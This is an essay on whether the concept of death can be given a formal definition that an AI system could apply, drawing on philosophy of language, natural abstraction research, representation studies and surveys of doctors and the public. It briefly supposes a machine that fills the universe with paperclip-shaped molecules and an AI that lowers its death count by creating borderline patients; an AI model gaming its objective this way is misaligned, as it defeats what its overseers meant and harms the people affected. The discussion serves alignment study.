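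The same problem arises with paperclips. People can easily test whether a strange object is a paperclip by seeing if it holds papers together. But suppose someone builds a machine that values paperclips for their own sake. He trains it on paperclips and near misses, such as staples, until it sorts new objects just as he does. Later, when the machine is much more powerful, it considers making paperclip-shaped molecules. The teacher would have decided, after some agonising, that these weren't real paperclips, but he never thought of them. No training example rules them out, so the machine fills the universe with them.

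### Weak points in the argument

The definition of poison has to account for dose, since water also kills in large enough amounts. It also has to mention a species. Zack Davis, in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), notes that the theobromine in chocolate is harmless to people in normal amounts but can kill a dog. A chemist who had never encountered a human would have no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. This shows only that "poison" depends on human biochemistry, not that it depends on what humans want.

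The brain poison is less clearly fatal than Yudkowsky suggests. Its victim breathes unaided, so he is alive under American law and would count as dead only under the higher-brain standard. People who find the poison obviously fatal are already assuming that standard. This makes the poison a poor example of a distinction everyone makes, but it may support Yudkowsky's conclusion, because people who know all the facts about the victim disagree about whether he is dead.

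The Schiavo case combines three questions: whether she was dead, whether she was a person, and whether it was wrong to remove the tube. The courts treated her as a living patient throughout and argued about her condition and what she would have wanted. Someone could therefore accept that personhood is a moral question and still hold that death is a biological one. This objection is good if the goal is to describe death, but weaker if the goal is to write an instruction, because whoever tells a machine to prevent deaths presumably wants it to protect something they value. An instruction that uses the biological category is wrong if that category doesn't match what they value.

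### How much prediction settles

The most doubtful step is the claim that prediction doesn't require distinguishing the loss of a kidney from the loss of a brain, because losing a brain changes far more of what a person will do.

Suppose a town has equal numbers of unharmed people, victims of the kidney poison and victims of the brain poison. An observer wants to predict ten yes-or-no facts about each person's next month. Nine of them, such as whether she will speak, greet her sister or pay her rent, are true of everyone except the brain victims. The tenth, a normal kidney test, is true of everyone except the kidney victims. The observer may sort people into two groups and must then, for each fact, make the same guess for everyone in a group. The error is the squared difference between the guess and the truth (1 or 0), so the best guess is the share of the group for whom the fact is true.

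| How the observer groups people | Average squared error per person, added up over the ten facts |
|---|---|
| No groups | 2.22 |
| Brain victims, and everyone else | 0.17 |
| Kidney victims, and everyone else | 1.50 |
| All poison victims, and the unharmed | 1.67 |

An observer with no concern for anyone's welfare would put the brain victims in their own group. Yudkowsky could reply that the list of facts was chosen to produce this result, and that a laboratory studying only blood chemistry would single out the kidney victims instead. That is true, but only a very narrow list would single them out. Brains affect speech, work, friendships and almost everything else an outsider might want to predict, so the grouping in his example is mostly explained by its usefulness for prediction.

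It helps less with a different pair of patients. A woman who is fully conscious but so completely paralysed that she can't even move her eyes will not speak, greet her sister or pay her rent, so she is identical to the brain victims on the ten facts above. Yet almost everybody would say she is alive and in urgent need of help. The observer could separate her from them by adding brain scans to the list. But someone has to decide how much a scan counts against nine facts about behaviour, and the obvious reason to give it a lot of weight is that people care whether she has experiences. This case seems to support Yudkowsky's conclusion better than his own example does.

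In *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, Cailin O'Connor takes a position in between. She uses sim-max games, models of communication in which an action succeeds more the better it suits the state of the world. Organisms in her models come to group together states in which similar actions have similar results. Their categories therefore track real structure, but only through what the organisms do about it. For most of history, the same actions suited every dead person, since treatment was pointless and the family could hold a funeral. It may be pointless to keep treating a ventilated patient whose body is still warm and whose heart is beating, so the usual actions no longer all fit.

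### Clusters held together by causes

A category can be real without having necessary and sufficient conditions. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many kinds in science are clusters of properties that a causal mechanism keeps together. Biological species are the standard example. Tigers share stripes, teeth and hunting habits because they interbreed and inherit these traits from common ancestors. No single trait is essential, so an albino tiger without stripes is still a tiger. The mechanism makes the cluster useful for prediction, so someone who sees the teeth can expect the hunting habits.

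Death fits this account well, because breathing, heartbeat and brain function depend on one another and normally fail together. Winston Chiong thinks that death is a cluster with no definition, but in *Brain Death without Definitions* he still accepts brain death as a refinement of an already fuzzy concept. On this view, a doctor can say that an ordinary corpse is dead without a theory of the organism as a whole, just as a zoologist can recognise a tiger without a definition.

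A ventilator interferes with the mechanism that keeps the properties together. Boyd's account explains why they normally occurred together and why a ventilator can separate them, but it doesn't determine what to call a patient who has half of them. Counting the properties would require deciding whether breathing matters as much as consciousness. Chiong can say that brain death is a sensible refinement, but a supporter of the circulatory standard can say the same of a stopped heart.

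In a comment on Davis's post, John Wentworth describes how this happens to words in general. People can create things that match only part of an old cluster, and they then have to argue about whether the word applies. He gives the example of creating new species of tree. Ventilators similarly led to patients who match only part of the old cluster for "dead".

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

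Wentworth is the main proponent of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts. In his comment he adds that natural concepts are discrete, meaning that no slightly different concept of a tree would work equally well. If he is right, people can mean the same thing by a word after hearing very few examples, and an AI system might arrive at the human concept of death without anyone defining it.

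Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a formal version. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, without observing it directly. Suppose that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

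H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

The first line, mediation, means that once Λ is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. H measures the uncertainty that remains, so the second line, redundancy, means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions. Two distant chunks of gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, which can be worked out from either, and they have nothing else in common.

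The main theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, each observation reveals it. Bob's latent mediates between the two observations, so it must contain anything that both reveal. Conversely, Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if each observation reveals it on its own, which is the redundancy condition. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

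Wentworth and Lorell also use the example of a biased coin. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and repeats this with another 1,000. For most coins the two batches agree, so "mostly heads" is a concept that can be learned from either batch. This fails for coins that are close to fair. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, about a quarter of batches will have more tails than heads, and two batches will give opposite answers more than a third of the time.

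Something similar seems to hold for death. Let X₁ be the reading from a pulse monitor and X₂ a recording of the brain's electrical activity. For an ordinary corpse, either one is good evidence that the person is dead. For a brain-dead patient on a ventilator, the pulse reading suggests life and the brain recording suggests death, so redundancy fails and the theorem no longer guarantees that Alice's concept matches Bob's. "Circulation has stopped" and "the brain has stopped" might each still be natural for some other pair of observations, but that wouldn't settle which one is death. Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist, and their theorem allows a concept to be natural in most cases but not in the disputed ones.

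### Evidence from trained models

Agreement between two models is evidence for the hypothesis only if they had little opportunity to learn the concept from each other or from the same people. Language models learn from human writing, so a model that uses "tree" as people do may have learned that usage from them. A better test would compare models trained on different kinds of data and account for how much they would agree by chance. To apply to death, the test would also need to include cases where some of the usual features of death are present and others are absent.

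Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested it on 1,024 captioned images, using 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Some of the vision models had learned from images alone. For each image, they compared its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. They also compared the overall pattern of similarities among all the items.

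To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and measured how similar the models then appeared. Bigger models score higher even on shuffled captions, partly because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and bigger models have more layers to compare. The correlation between overall similarity and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart those things are.

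Other researchers dispute the negative half of that conclusion. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend remained positive when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best match, so they regard convergence in the overall pattern as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports convergence both among close neighbours and in the wider network that links all the items, but much weaker convergence when distances must also match. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the links the models shared in that network were between nearest neighbours anyway.

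Agreement also falls as the comparison becomes finer. Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger sets of images if the number of neighbours stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to scale. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 images but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so overlap in the larger set depends on much smaller differences.

These results are fairly good evidence that models share some structure they didn't get from a common source. But two models can agree on which cases are neighbours and still draw a category's boundary in different places. If patients A, B, C and D form a line from healthy to decayed, both models can place B next to A and C, while one classes only A and B as alive and the other also includes C.

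Studies of words and categories bear more directly on boundaries. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether language models could pick the more typical of two members of a category, such as a robin over a penguin for birds. The models did better when human data showed a wider gap in typicality between the two, as one would expect if models learn the centre of a category more reliably than its finer gradations.

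However, people and language models often differ even in the typical examples they give. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name members of categories and compared their answers with older data from people. For a tree, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", against 31% of people's first answers. Across 14 categories, models and people had the same most common answer in only five. The models mostly chose answers that some people also give, but agreed with each other far more than people do. Because the models have similar training data, their agreement is weak evidence that the world forces the concept on them. A model that names an oak first may still classify every tree correctly.

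*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) identified 65 concepts that models could not reliably convey in words. Earlier studies had measured human agreement on 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or highly on 76% of those 37. On parody, for example, trained coders reached an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Among 679 concepts that models conveyed better, people agreed poorly on 53%. The comparison is rough because the human studies used their own materials, but it suggests that the concepts people share and the concepts models share are not all the same.

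None of these experiments tested the boundary of death, but some older data would suit a test of category boundaries in general. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg published ratings for 449 items in 18 categories, which *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) has digitised. The ratings cover how typical an item is of its category and how certain people are that it belongs there. A dress, for instance, is more typical clothing than a Band-Aid. Similar ratings for death would need to include patients who had lost consciousness, circulation and memory in different combinations. To test convergence rather than imitation, researchers would also have to compare models that had never read the human debate about such patients.

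### Concepts that depend on the mind using them

In 2022, Yudkowsky expected an AI system's concepts to be almost entirely alien, but he has since moderated his position. In a 2024 discussion with Wentworth, he expected overlap on concepts that serve only to predict nature, such as electrons. He expected less overlap on concepts that depend on the actions available to a mind, and the least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. For example, whether something is "easy to understand" depends on the kind of mind trying to understand it, and a system that never experiences effort might have no such concept. He considers human values heavily reflective.

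Wentworth largely agreed about how a machine would think, but replied that "easy for a human to understand" could still be a natural concept for predicting humans. Another participant compared this to predicting students' mistakes in a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the correct answer. Similarly, a system that predicts what hospitals, courts and families do needs to know when doctors will sign a death certificate and when relatives will hold a funeral. So even if the line between life and death depends on human values, learning where it is would help a system predict humans.

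This seems to me the strongest reply to Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, but it covers only lines that people have already drawn.

Jahi McMath's doctors and her family drew the line between life and death in different places, and a system could predict both lines without learning which to use. For a kind of patient nobody has considered, there may be no line to predict. Even a system that can predict exactly where people draw the line won't necessarily act on it.

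### Boundaries that mislead

Davis agrees that values affect categories, but only by determining what somebody wants to predict. The data then determine which boundary predicts it best. Suppose a number from 1 to 8 is chosen at random and someone has to guess how big it is. With no information, the average squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces this only to 5, while learning whether it is above or below 4.5 reduces it to 1.25. Each answer rules out half of the numbers, but only the second grouping puts similar sizes together. Someone who cared about divisibility instead of size would have good reason to prefer odd and even.

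On this account, dolphins belong with fish for someone interested in where animals live, and with mammals for someone interested in their anatomy. A brain-dead patient on a ventilator belongs with the living if the question is about metabolism, and with the dead if it is about what she will ever say or feel. Davis accepts that the mathematics doesn't determine which question to ask. So he and Yudkowsky disagree less about such patients than it first appears, since the rival medical standards differ mainly over which question matters. Even after people choose a question, the data may not contain a gap between the living and the dead. A patient with dementia loses memory gradually, so if memory is what matters, no point in the decline stands out as the best place for a boundary.

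Davis is mainly concerned with people who choose a boundary for its effects instead of its accuracy. A dealer delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars, with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. He explains that by "gold" he means gold bars and also silver bars with odd serial numbers. If the buyer knew this definition in advance, the dealer has not deceived him in the ordinary sense, but the buyer is no better informed than one who knows that a third of the bars this dealer calls gold are really silver. Davis concludes that adopting a less accurate category has the same effect on information as lying a certain proportion of the time.

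Brain death may be a real example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists rising medical costs and interest in organ transplants among the motives for the Harvard committee's 1968 proposal. Nair-Collins and Miller (2017) consider the conventional view of brain death mistaken and think it survives because of its connection with transplants and the rule against taking vital organs from living donors. If they are right, the word "dead" can mislead a family who take it to mean that the body has stopped working.

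But a motive for drawing a boundary doesn't show that the boundary is wrong. Doctors who wanted organs might also have been correct that a patient without a functioning brain is dead, and ventilators had made a decision necessary in any case. Incentives can also favor the circulatory standard. Under that standard, a hospital that earns bonuses for low mortality could keep brain-dead patients on ventilators and report them as survivors.

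### When the edge matters

If death has a natural core and a boundary that depends on values, many systems can ignore the boundary. Suppose a policy leads to c deaths that everybody recognises and e cases that people dispute. Any definition that gets the core right will count between c and c + e deaths. If policy A leads to 100 clear deaths and 5 disputed cases, its count is between 100 and 105. If policy B leads to 130 clear deaths and 10 disputed cases, its count is between 130 and 140. Policy A is better under any such definition, so a system can choose between the two policies without settling the disputed cases.

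Policy C has 95 clear deaths and 20 disputed ones, so its count is between 95 and 115. This range overlaps with policy A's, so the choice between A and C can depend on the definition. In the earlier example of machines that keep blood circulating in 1,000 bodies, there were 600 disputed deaths and none that every standard counted. The total could be anything from 0 to 600 and depends entirely on the definition.

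The exact boundary of the category therefore matters little for national mortality statistics, where disputed cases are a tiny share of the total, but it matters a great deal in transplant surgery, where a single classification decides whether surgeons may remove a heart. It also matters for any system that can easily produce disputed cases. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine's classifications matched its teacher's for every paperclip that existed, and the difference between their concepts became important only because the machine could make new ones.

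The core of clear cases can also shrink. In 1940, a patient whose whole brain had stopped working was clearly dead, because his heart stopped within minutes. Ventilators made such patients borderline cases without changing anyone's values. An AI system trying to reduce its count of deaths might turn many more patients into borderline cases by keeping organs running or storing brain scans, even if it agreed with its teachers about every patient they had ever shown it.

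## Concepts that depend on human practice

A ventilated patient can show some of the usual signs of death but not others, and doctors, courts and families eventually decide how to treat her. Some philosophers think that how people treat such patients helps determine whether they are dead. A concept is practice-dependent if what people do, decide or accept at least partly determines what falls under it. Values shape a practice, but so do laws, training, habits and occasional arbitrary decisions. If death is practice-dependent, even a complete description of the patient's body might not settle whether she is dead.

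### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that practice fixes what a word refers to. If English speakers had always used "dead" for people who are asleep, "my uncle is dead" would be true whenever he was asleep. Every word depends on practice in this way, including "electron" and "even number", so this kind of dependence doesn't prevent a formal definition.

A stronger version is that practice decides the borderline cases. A jogger is alive and a skeleton is dead whatever anyone thinks, but the status of a donor five minutes after his heart stops may depend on how his community has settled such cases. According to *When are you dead enough to be a donor?*, Alan Shewmon, who collected the cases of long survival after brain death, suggested a related view in 2010: the inherited concept of death is ambiguous, and people can refine it in two ways. Under one refinement,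 consciousness and the circulation of oxygenated blood must have stopped irreversibly. Under the other, which he meant for doctors declaring death, they need only have stopped permanently. A donor whom doctors could revive but won't is dead only under the second. If the inherited concept allows both refinements, a hospital can adopt either one without making a mistake.

*Death pluralism* (Díaz-Cobacho, Molina-Pérez and Rodríguez-Arias, 2023) reports that some countries have started to take people's beliefs into account when determining death. Someone who accepts the second version can say that these countries are deciding an open question, while someone who rejects it can say that they are tolerating a mistake out of respect for the family. Both interpretations fit the policy, so its existence is not evidence for practice-dependence.

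The strongest version of the view that the concept of death depends on human practice is that practice can make it true that someone is dead. The clearest case is a man whom an Ohio court declared dead while he was living in another state.

### A dead man in court

Donald Miller Jr. vanished from his home in Ohio in the 1980s after losing his job, and in 1994 a court declared him legally dead. He came back around 2005, learned of the ruling from his parents, and in 2013 asked a judge to reverse it so that he could get a driver's licence. The judge, Allan Davis, acknowledged that Miller seemed to be in good health, but refused because the time limit for changing a death ruling was three years. *Ohio judge tells man he's still legally dead* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2013) reports that Davis told Miller "you're still deceased as far as the law is concerned". Miller's former wife had opposed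 the request because she couldn't afford to repay the Social Security benefits that she and the children had received.

Under Chapter 2121 of the Ohio Revised Code, a court may presume that a person has died if nobody has heard from him for five years, or sooner if he disappeared while in some specific danger. Ohio law then treats the date of the court's decree as the date of death, although that date is not an estimate of when the person actually died. The decree also dissolves the person's marriage, which stays dissolved even if he returns in time to have the decree cancelled.

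The rules for presuming a missing person dead vary by state. Courts historically required an absence of seven years, but according to the Campbell Law Observer's *"Legal Zombies" walk among us*, no length of absence is enough by itself in North Carolina or Maryland. Two people who disappear on the same day can therefore differ in legal status because they lived in different states.

Legal death of this kind depends entirely on practice, but it is easy to specify formally. A program could determine from court records whether a person is legally dead, without any information about bodies. So a concept can depend on practice and still have an exact definition, as checkmate does.

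The case is weaker evidence about death in the ordinary sense. The same chapter makes certain acts as valid "as if the presumed decedent were in fact dead", and it allows a court to cancel the decree on proof that he is "in fact alive". The drafters therefore assumed that a decree could not change whether a person was actually alive. The dispute in court was about a licence and some money, and nobody there doubted that Miller was alive.

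The bioethicist Robert Veatch applied something like the strongest version to real patients. According to *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* (Nair-Collins and Gerend, 2015), Veatch argued that in organ donation the word "dead" has come to mean having lost full moral standing as a member of the human community. Calling a donor dead then means that surgeons may acceptably take the donor's organs, and the dead donor rule only forbids them to take vital organs when doing so is unacceptable. Veatch accepted this consequence and called the rule "true by definition". But most people who appeal to the rule want the donor's death to be a reason why the surgery is acceptable, and on Veatch's definition it can't be one.

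### Following the rule for "dead"

A more general argument for practice-dependence comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what it is to follow a rule correctly. One of his examples is a pupil learning to continue a number series by adding 2. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) uses the series 2, 4, 8 to show that different rules can fit the same numbers. Someone who doubles each time continues with 16, and someone who alternately adds 2 and 4 continues with 10. The formula 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988 also gives 2, 4 and 8 as its first three terms, but its fourth term is 7004.

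The same thing can happen with "dead". Suppose a doctor has certified 10,000 deaths using the rule that a person is dead when circulation has stopped for good. Then she meets a patient whose blood has been replaced with a synthetic fluid, which a pump moves around his body to deliver oxygen. His brain has stopped working but his kidneys have not. Both readings of her rule fit all 10,000 certificates, but he is dead if the rule was about blood and alive if it was about whatever delivers oxygen.

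She could try to settle this with another rule, such as "circulation means the movement of blood, or of anything that does the same job". But blood also carries hormones and fights infection. If the fluid does neither, she needs a further rule for what counts as the same job, and that rule will need interpreting too. Wittgenstein argued that such a chain of interpretations can't make an application of a rule correct, because any application fits the rule under some interpretation.

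Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical problem in 1982 by asking what fact about a speaker could make it true that she meant one rule and not another that also fits everything she has done. The doctor's record fits both rules, and any formula she had in mind needs interpreting. Kripke argued that what she would have said about the patient with the synthetic fluid doesn't settle the question either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she would have said "dead" because she was tired, that wouldn't make "dead" correct by her own rule.

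On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepted that no private fact settles what a speaker means by a word. She uses it correctly if the people who trained her, and who check her work, would accept her use. Other philosophers, including John McDowell, think that Kripke misread him. They think Wittgenstein wanted to show that following a rule doesn't usually involve interpreting it, and that a trained person just goes on in the usual way. Practice has an important role in both readings, so the dispute matters less here than it does to scholars of Wittgenstein.

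The argument is about rules in general, however, which limits what it can show about death. It applies equally to "add 2", and nobody concludes that addition has no formal definition. Nearly everyone who has learned arithmetic continues in the same way when they meet a new number, whereas doctors who had learned to recognize death from ordinary cases might well disagree about the patient with the synthetic fluid. But that disagreement would be a fact about doctors and such patients, which can't be derived from the nature of rules.

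### Open texture and vagueness

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, coined the term "open texture" for the possibility that the rules for a concept with clear present uses won't settle a new case. In a 1945 paper, he asked what people would say about an animal that seemed to be a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or that could come back to life after dying. People recognise cats without difficulty, but they have no rule ready for these cases.

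Open texture is different from vagueness. "Bald" is vague because some existing heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and a legislator could remove the vagueness by setting a minimum number of hairs. Open texture can remain even then, because the next difficult case may differ in some respect that the rule doesn't mention. For example, surgeons might cover a bald man's head with plastic fibres that grow like hair.

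The imaginary statute that counts a person as dead after sixty minutes without blood flow to the brain, at normal body temperature, is hardly vague. But suppose the synthetic fluid works so well that a patient whose brain has received it instead of blood for an hour is awake and talking. A machine applying the statute would record her as dead. The legislator could add "or any substitute for blood", which would be correct until somebody found a way to supply neurons with oxygen from an implant. One of these amendments might be the last one needed, but nobody could know that when they wrote it.

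H. L. A. Hart applied the idea of open texture to legal rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Some of his doubtful cases are merely vague, so he used "open texture" more loosely than Waismann did. He gave two reasons why legislators can't avoid a penumbra. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than a child's enjoyment of a toy car, so a judge has to choose when the case arises.

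Better forecasting, perhaps by an AI system, could help with the first of Hart's reasons but not with the second.

### From practice to impossibility

Some people conclude from practice-dependence that a formal definition of death is impossible. The argument has three premises:

1. What counts as a death depends at least partly on what people do, decide or accept.
2. No finite set of rules captures how people would extend that practice to every possible new case.
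3. A formal definition is a finite set of rules that a procedure can apply without further human judgement.

It follows that no formal definition of death would be correct in every possible case.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues more broadly that tasks people do entirely on computers can require knowledge that would be destroyed by formalising it. One example is planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. Li's reason is that the knowledge needed arises in the conversation between the doctor and the family.

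This claim is plausible for what "quality of life" means to a patient who has never talked about it, but whether her heart has stopped doesn't depend on a conversation. Li adds that a diagnosis signed by a doctor is a different social act from the same diagnosis produced by an algorithm. The same is true of death certificates, but who may certify a death is a separate question from what death is.

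The first premise adds little to the argument. Its weakest version applies to "even number", which has a formal definition, and its strongest version applies to legal death in Ohio, which nearly has one. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise, which could be true for two reasons. First, people may have no settled way of extending "dead" to some new cases. A definition that abstained on those cases, as Carnap's robot does, would then describe the current concept accurately. Second, people may extend the word in a definite way that no finite set of rules could describe. The rule-following argument doesn't establish this, because it shows only that past uses of a word don't determine how people will use it in future. A finite set of rules might still describe those future uses.

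Even if both objections are right, nobody can write a definition of death today and know that it will match what people come to accept in cases they haven't thought of. This weaker conclusion is still a problem for anyone who must instruct a machine that might bring such cases about.

### Corpses, water and jade

A simple reply to practice-dependence is that most corpses are dead whatever anyone decides. Dinosaurs died long before there were people to have practices, and a court ruling that a skeleton was alive would not make it so. Someone might answer that "the dinosaur is dead" is true only because people use "dead" as they do, but that is just the weakest version of practice-dependence. Practice gave the word its meaning, and given that meaning, the dinosaur's condition makes the sentence true. The reply defeats the strongest version as a claim about death in general, but it does not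 refute the claim about borderline cases, because dinosaurs and skeletons are clearly dead.

A more ambitious reply is that practice may fix a word's reference, and scientists can then discover what the word refers to. Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this idea in the 1970s. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He held that the liquid isn't water, and wasn't in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the difference. On his account, people use "water" for whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff in their own lakes. Chemists later found that this nature is H₂O, and that definition was correct even before speakers knew it.

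People might have fixed the reference of "dead" in the same way, by applying it to ordinary corpses and anything else in the same underlying condition. *Is Death Irreversible?* (2023) argues that biological facts specify even the commonsense concept of death. Michael Nair-Collins of Florida State University has proposed one such condition. He holds that an organism dies when it can no longer sustain homeostasis (a stable internal state) and cellular respiration (the process by which cells get energy), so he considers brain-dead patients on ventilators to be alive. According to the FSU College of Medicine's *Nair-Collins Explores Biological Reality vs. Social Constructions of Death*, he accepts that laws about death are social constructions but denies that death itself is one.

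*Defining Death* (2024), the *American Journal of Bioethics* paper he was replying to, calls for the debate to move from biology to the ethical and social considerations that bear on what it calls "civil death". The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, because a brain-dead patient could be biologically alive and also have reached the point at which a society should treat her as dead. The disagreement would then be mainly over whether the word "dead" should describe her biological state or how society should treat her.

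Water samples share many properties, and their molecular structure explains why they boil, freeze and dissolve salt as they do, so chemists had a good reason to define water by that structure. Corpses also share many properties. An ordinary corpse has no circulation, brain function or consciousness, and its cells soon stop respiring too. But no single failure explains the rest, since a failing heart can stop the brain and a failing brain can stop the heart. Death may be more like jade, another of Putnam's examples. Chemists found that people had been using the word for two clearly different minerals, but this didn't determine how people should use it afterwards, and they went on calling both minerals jade.

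Jeff McMahan would probably agree with that comparison. In *An Alternative to Brain Death*, he says it is a common mistake to believe that death is one concept or that it is a biological phenomenon. Lizza (2018), in *Defining Death*, argues that even the biological account involves a choice. In his view, what it means for a living thing to be integrated "as a whole" depends on what kind of thing one takes it to be, and interests and values influence that judgment. Circulating blood is good evidence of integration if the patient is a human body, but much weaker evidence if she is essentially a thinking being.

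Biologists could still discover something that people would accept as what they had meant by "death" all along, much as people accepted that whales are not fish. But a new definition of death, unlike the reclassification of whales, could prevent some patients from getting organ transplants.

### Describing the practice itself

The third reply is that practice does decide some cases, but practices are physical too, since doctors, judges and law books are all made of atoms. If a complete enough description of the world includes the people in it, it also includes whatever their practice depends on. Somebody could then, in principle, use that description to define death as whatever those people would call death.

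This is a fairly convincing answer to the strict claim of impossibility. If there are finitely many distinguishable cases, and people would give some answer or none to each, then an exact function from cases to answers exists. But existence is a very low standard. If 40 yes-or-no facts describe each patient, there are about 1.1 trillion possible patients, and a panel that judged one every second would take almost 35,000 years. A short rule could handle most of those cases, because they are impossible or obvious. The panel would be needed for the cases where short rules fail, which are the ones that made people want a definition.

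The function also needs a date. Americans in 1940 might well have said that a warm body with a beating heart and no working brain was alive. The model statute has counted such a patient as dead since 1981. An engineer with accurate descriptions of the practice in both years still wouldn't know which year to use. Using the practice of the distant future instead would require predicting how people will change their minds, and some of those changes might be for the worse.

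Publishing the function could also change the practice. Li observes that a regulator's interpretation of a statute alters what the statute means. Similarly, if families learned that hospitals would treat the patient with the synthetic fluid as dead, some would object, and hospitals might then stop doing so, which would make the definition inaccurate.

Kripke's objection about mistakes is harder to answer than any of these. People have sometimes taken a deeply unconscious person for dead, and everyone agrees that they were wrong. A function that records what people would say includes such errors. The obvious repair is to record what people would say if they were well informed and unbiased. "Well informed" is manageable for physical facts, but identifying a bias requires knowing which considerations are irrelevant to whether a patient is dead, which is part of what the definition was supposed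 to settle.

### What people say about death

Experiments on the ordinary concept of death show how serious this difficulty is. Nair-Collins and Gerend gave people recruited online a story about a patient who is irreversibly unconscious and can't breathe without a machine, and whose organs a surgeon then removes. In the good version of the first study, the patient, John, had wanted to be a donor and his family agreed. In the bad version, the surgeon acted without consent and out of prejudice. In the second study, the patient was an unidentified homeless man. In the good version, a court-appointed guardian agreed to the donation. In the bad version, the surgeon took the organs at night, against the guardian's wishes, to earn a bonus. The patient's physical condition was the same in both versions of each story.

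| Participants who answered yes | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (219 people): he was already dead before the surgery | 69% | 34% |
| Study 1: the surgeon caused his death | 20% | 62% |
| Study 2 (267 people): he was already dead before the surgery | 54% | 35% |
| Study 2: the surgeon caused his death | 33% | 66% |

Nair-Collins and Gerend suggest that participants may have wanted to blame the bad surgeon and adjusted their view of the facts to fit, which would be an error. Alternatively, death may be partly a moral concept, as Veatch thought, in which case participants applied it correctly. The experiments can't show which explanation is right. An engineer would need to know, because the surgeon's motives belong in the definition of death only if the concept is partly moral. If participants were mistaken, the engineer would need to remove the influence of those motives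 from the data.

The second explanation is hard to believe in full. It would mean that whether a patient was alive could depend on the surgeon wanting a boat. Participants also had to choose between two answers, and some may have picked "not already dead" because it was the only way to say that the surgeon had done something terrible. They also rated their agreement on a five-point scale, on which 3 meant "unsure". In the first study the averages were 3.6 for the good version and 2.4 for the bad one, so typical participants were not very sure of either answer. Still, the effect appeared in two samples with quite different stories, and it is large enough to show that quick judgements about death do not reflect only a biological concept.

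Surveys that don't involve a villain also find disagreement about who is dead. In a telephone survey of 1,351 Ohio residents, published in 2004, 86.2% regarded a brain-dead patient as dead, 57.2% said the same of a comatose patient and 34% of a vegetative one. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* reports those figures alongside a Brazilian study in which 77% of hospital patients did not think of brain death as death. In Poland, 82.5% of 269 nursing and midwifery students accepted the medical definition of brain death and 87.4% refused to equate a vegetative state with death, according to *Polish Nursing and Midwifery Master's Students' Perceptions of Ethical and Legal Dilemmas*. The samples and questions differ too much for a fair comparison between countries. People sometimes wake from comas, so some of the Ohioans who regarded a comatose patient as dead presumably misunderstood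 the condition. Their answers would then be evidence about medical knowledge rather than the meaning of "dead".

Asking experts may not prevent such misunderstandings, because specialists don't agree about death either. Putnam thought that ordinary speakers often rely on specialists to determine what a word applies to, as most people do with "gold". But in *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, 54% of the 192 respondents said that brain death and cardiac death are not the same state. Sixty-nine per cent said they were comfortable diagnosing brain death because its conceptual basis makes it equivalent to the death of the patient. When the researchers asked those 133 neurologists to state that concept in their own words, 44% either restated the criterion or wrote nothing. Only 10% mentioned the loss of integration, the usual official reason. So doctors can follow much the same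 procedure without sharing a definition, and learning the procedure from them would not teach a machine why it was correct.

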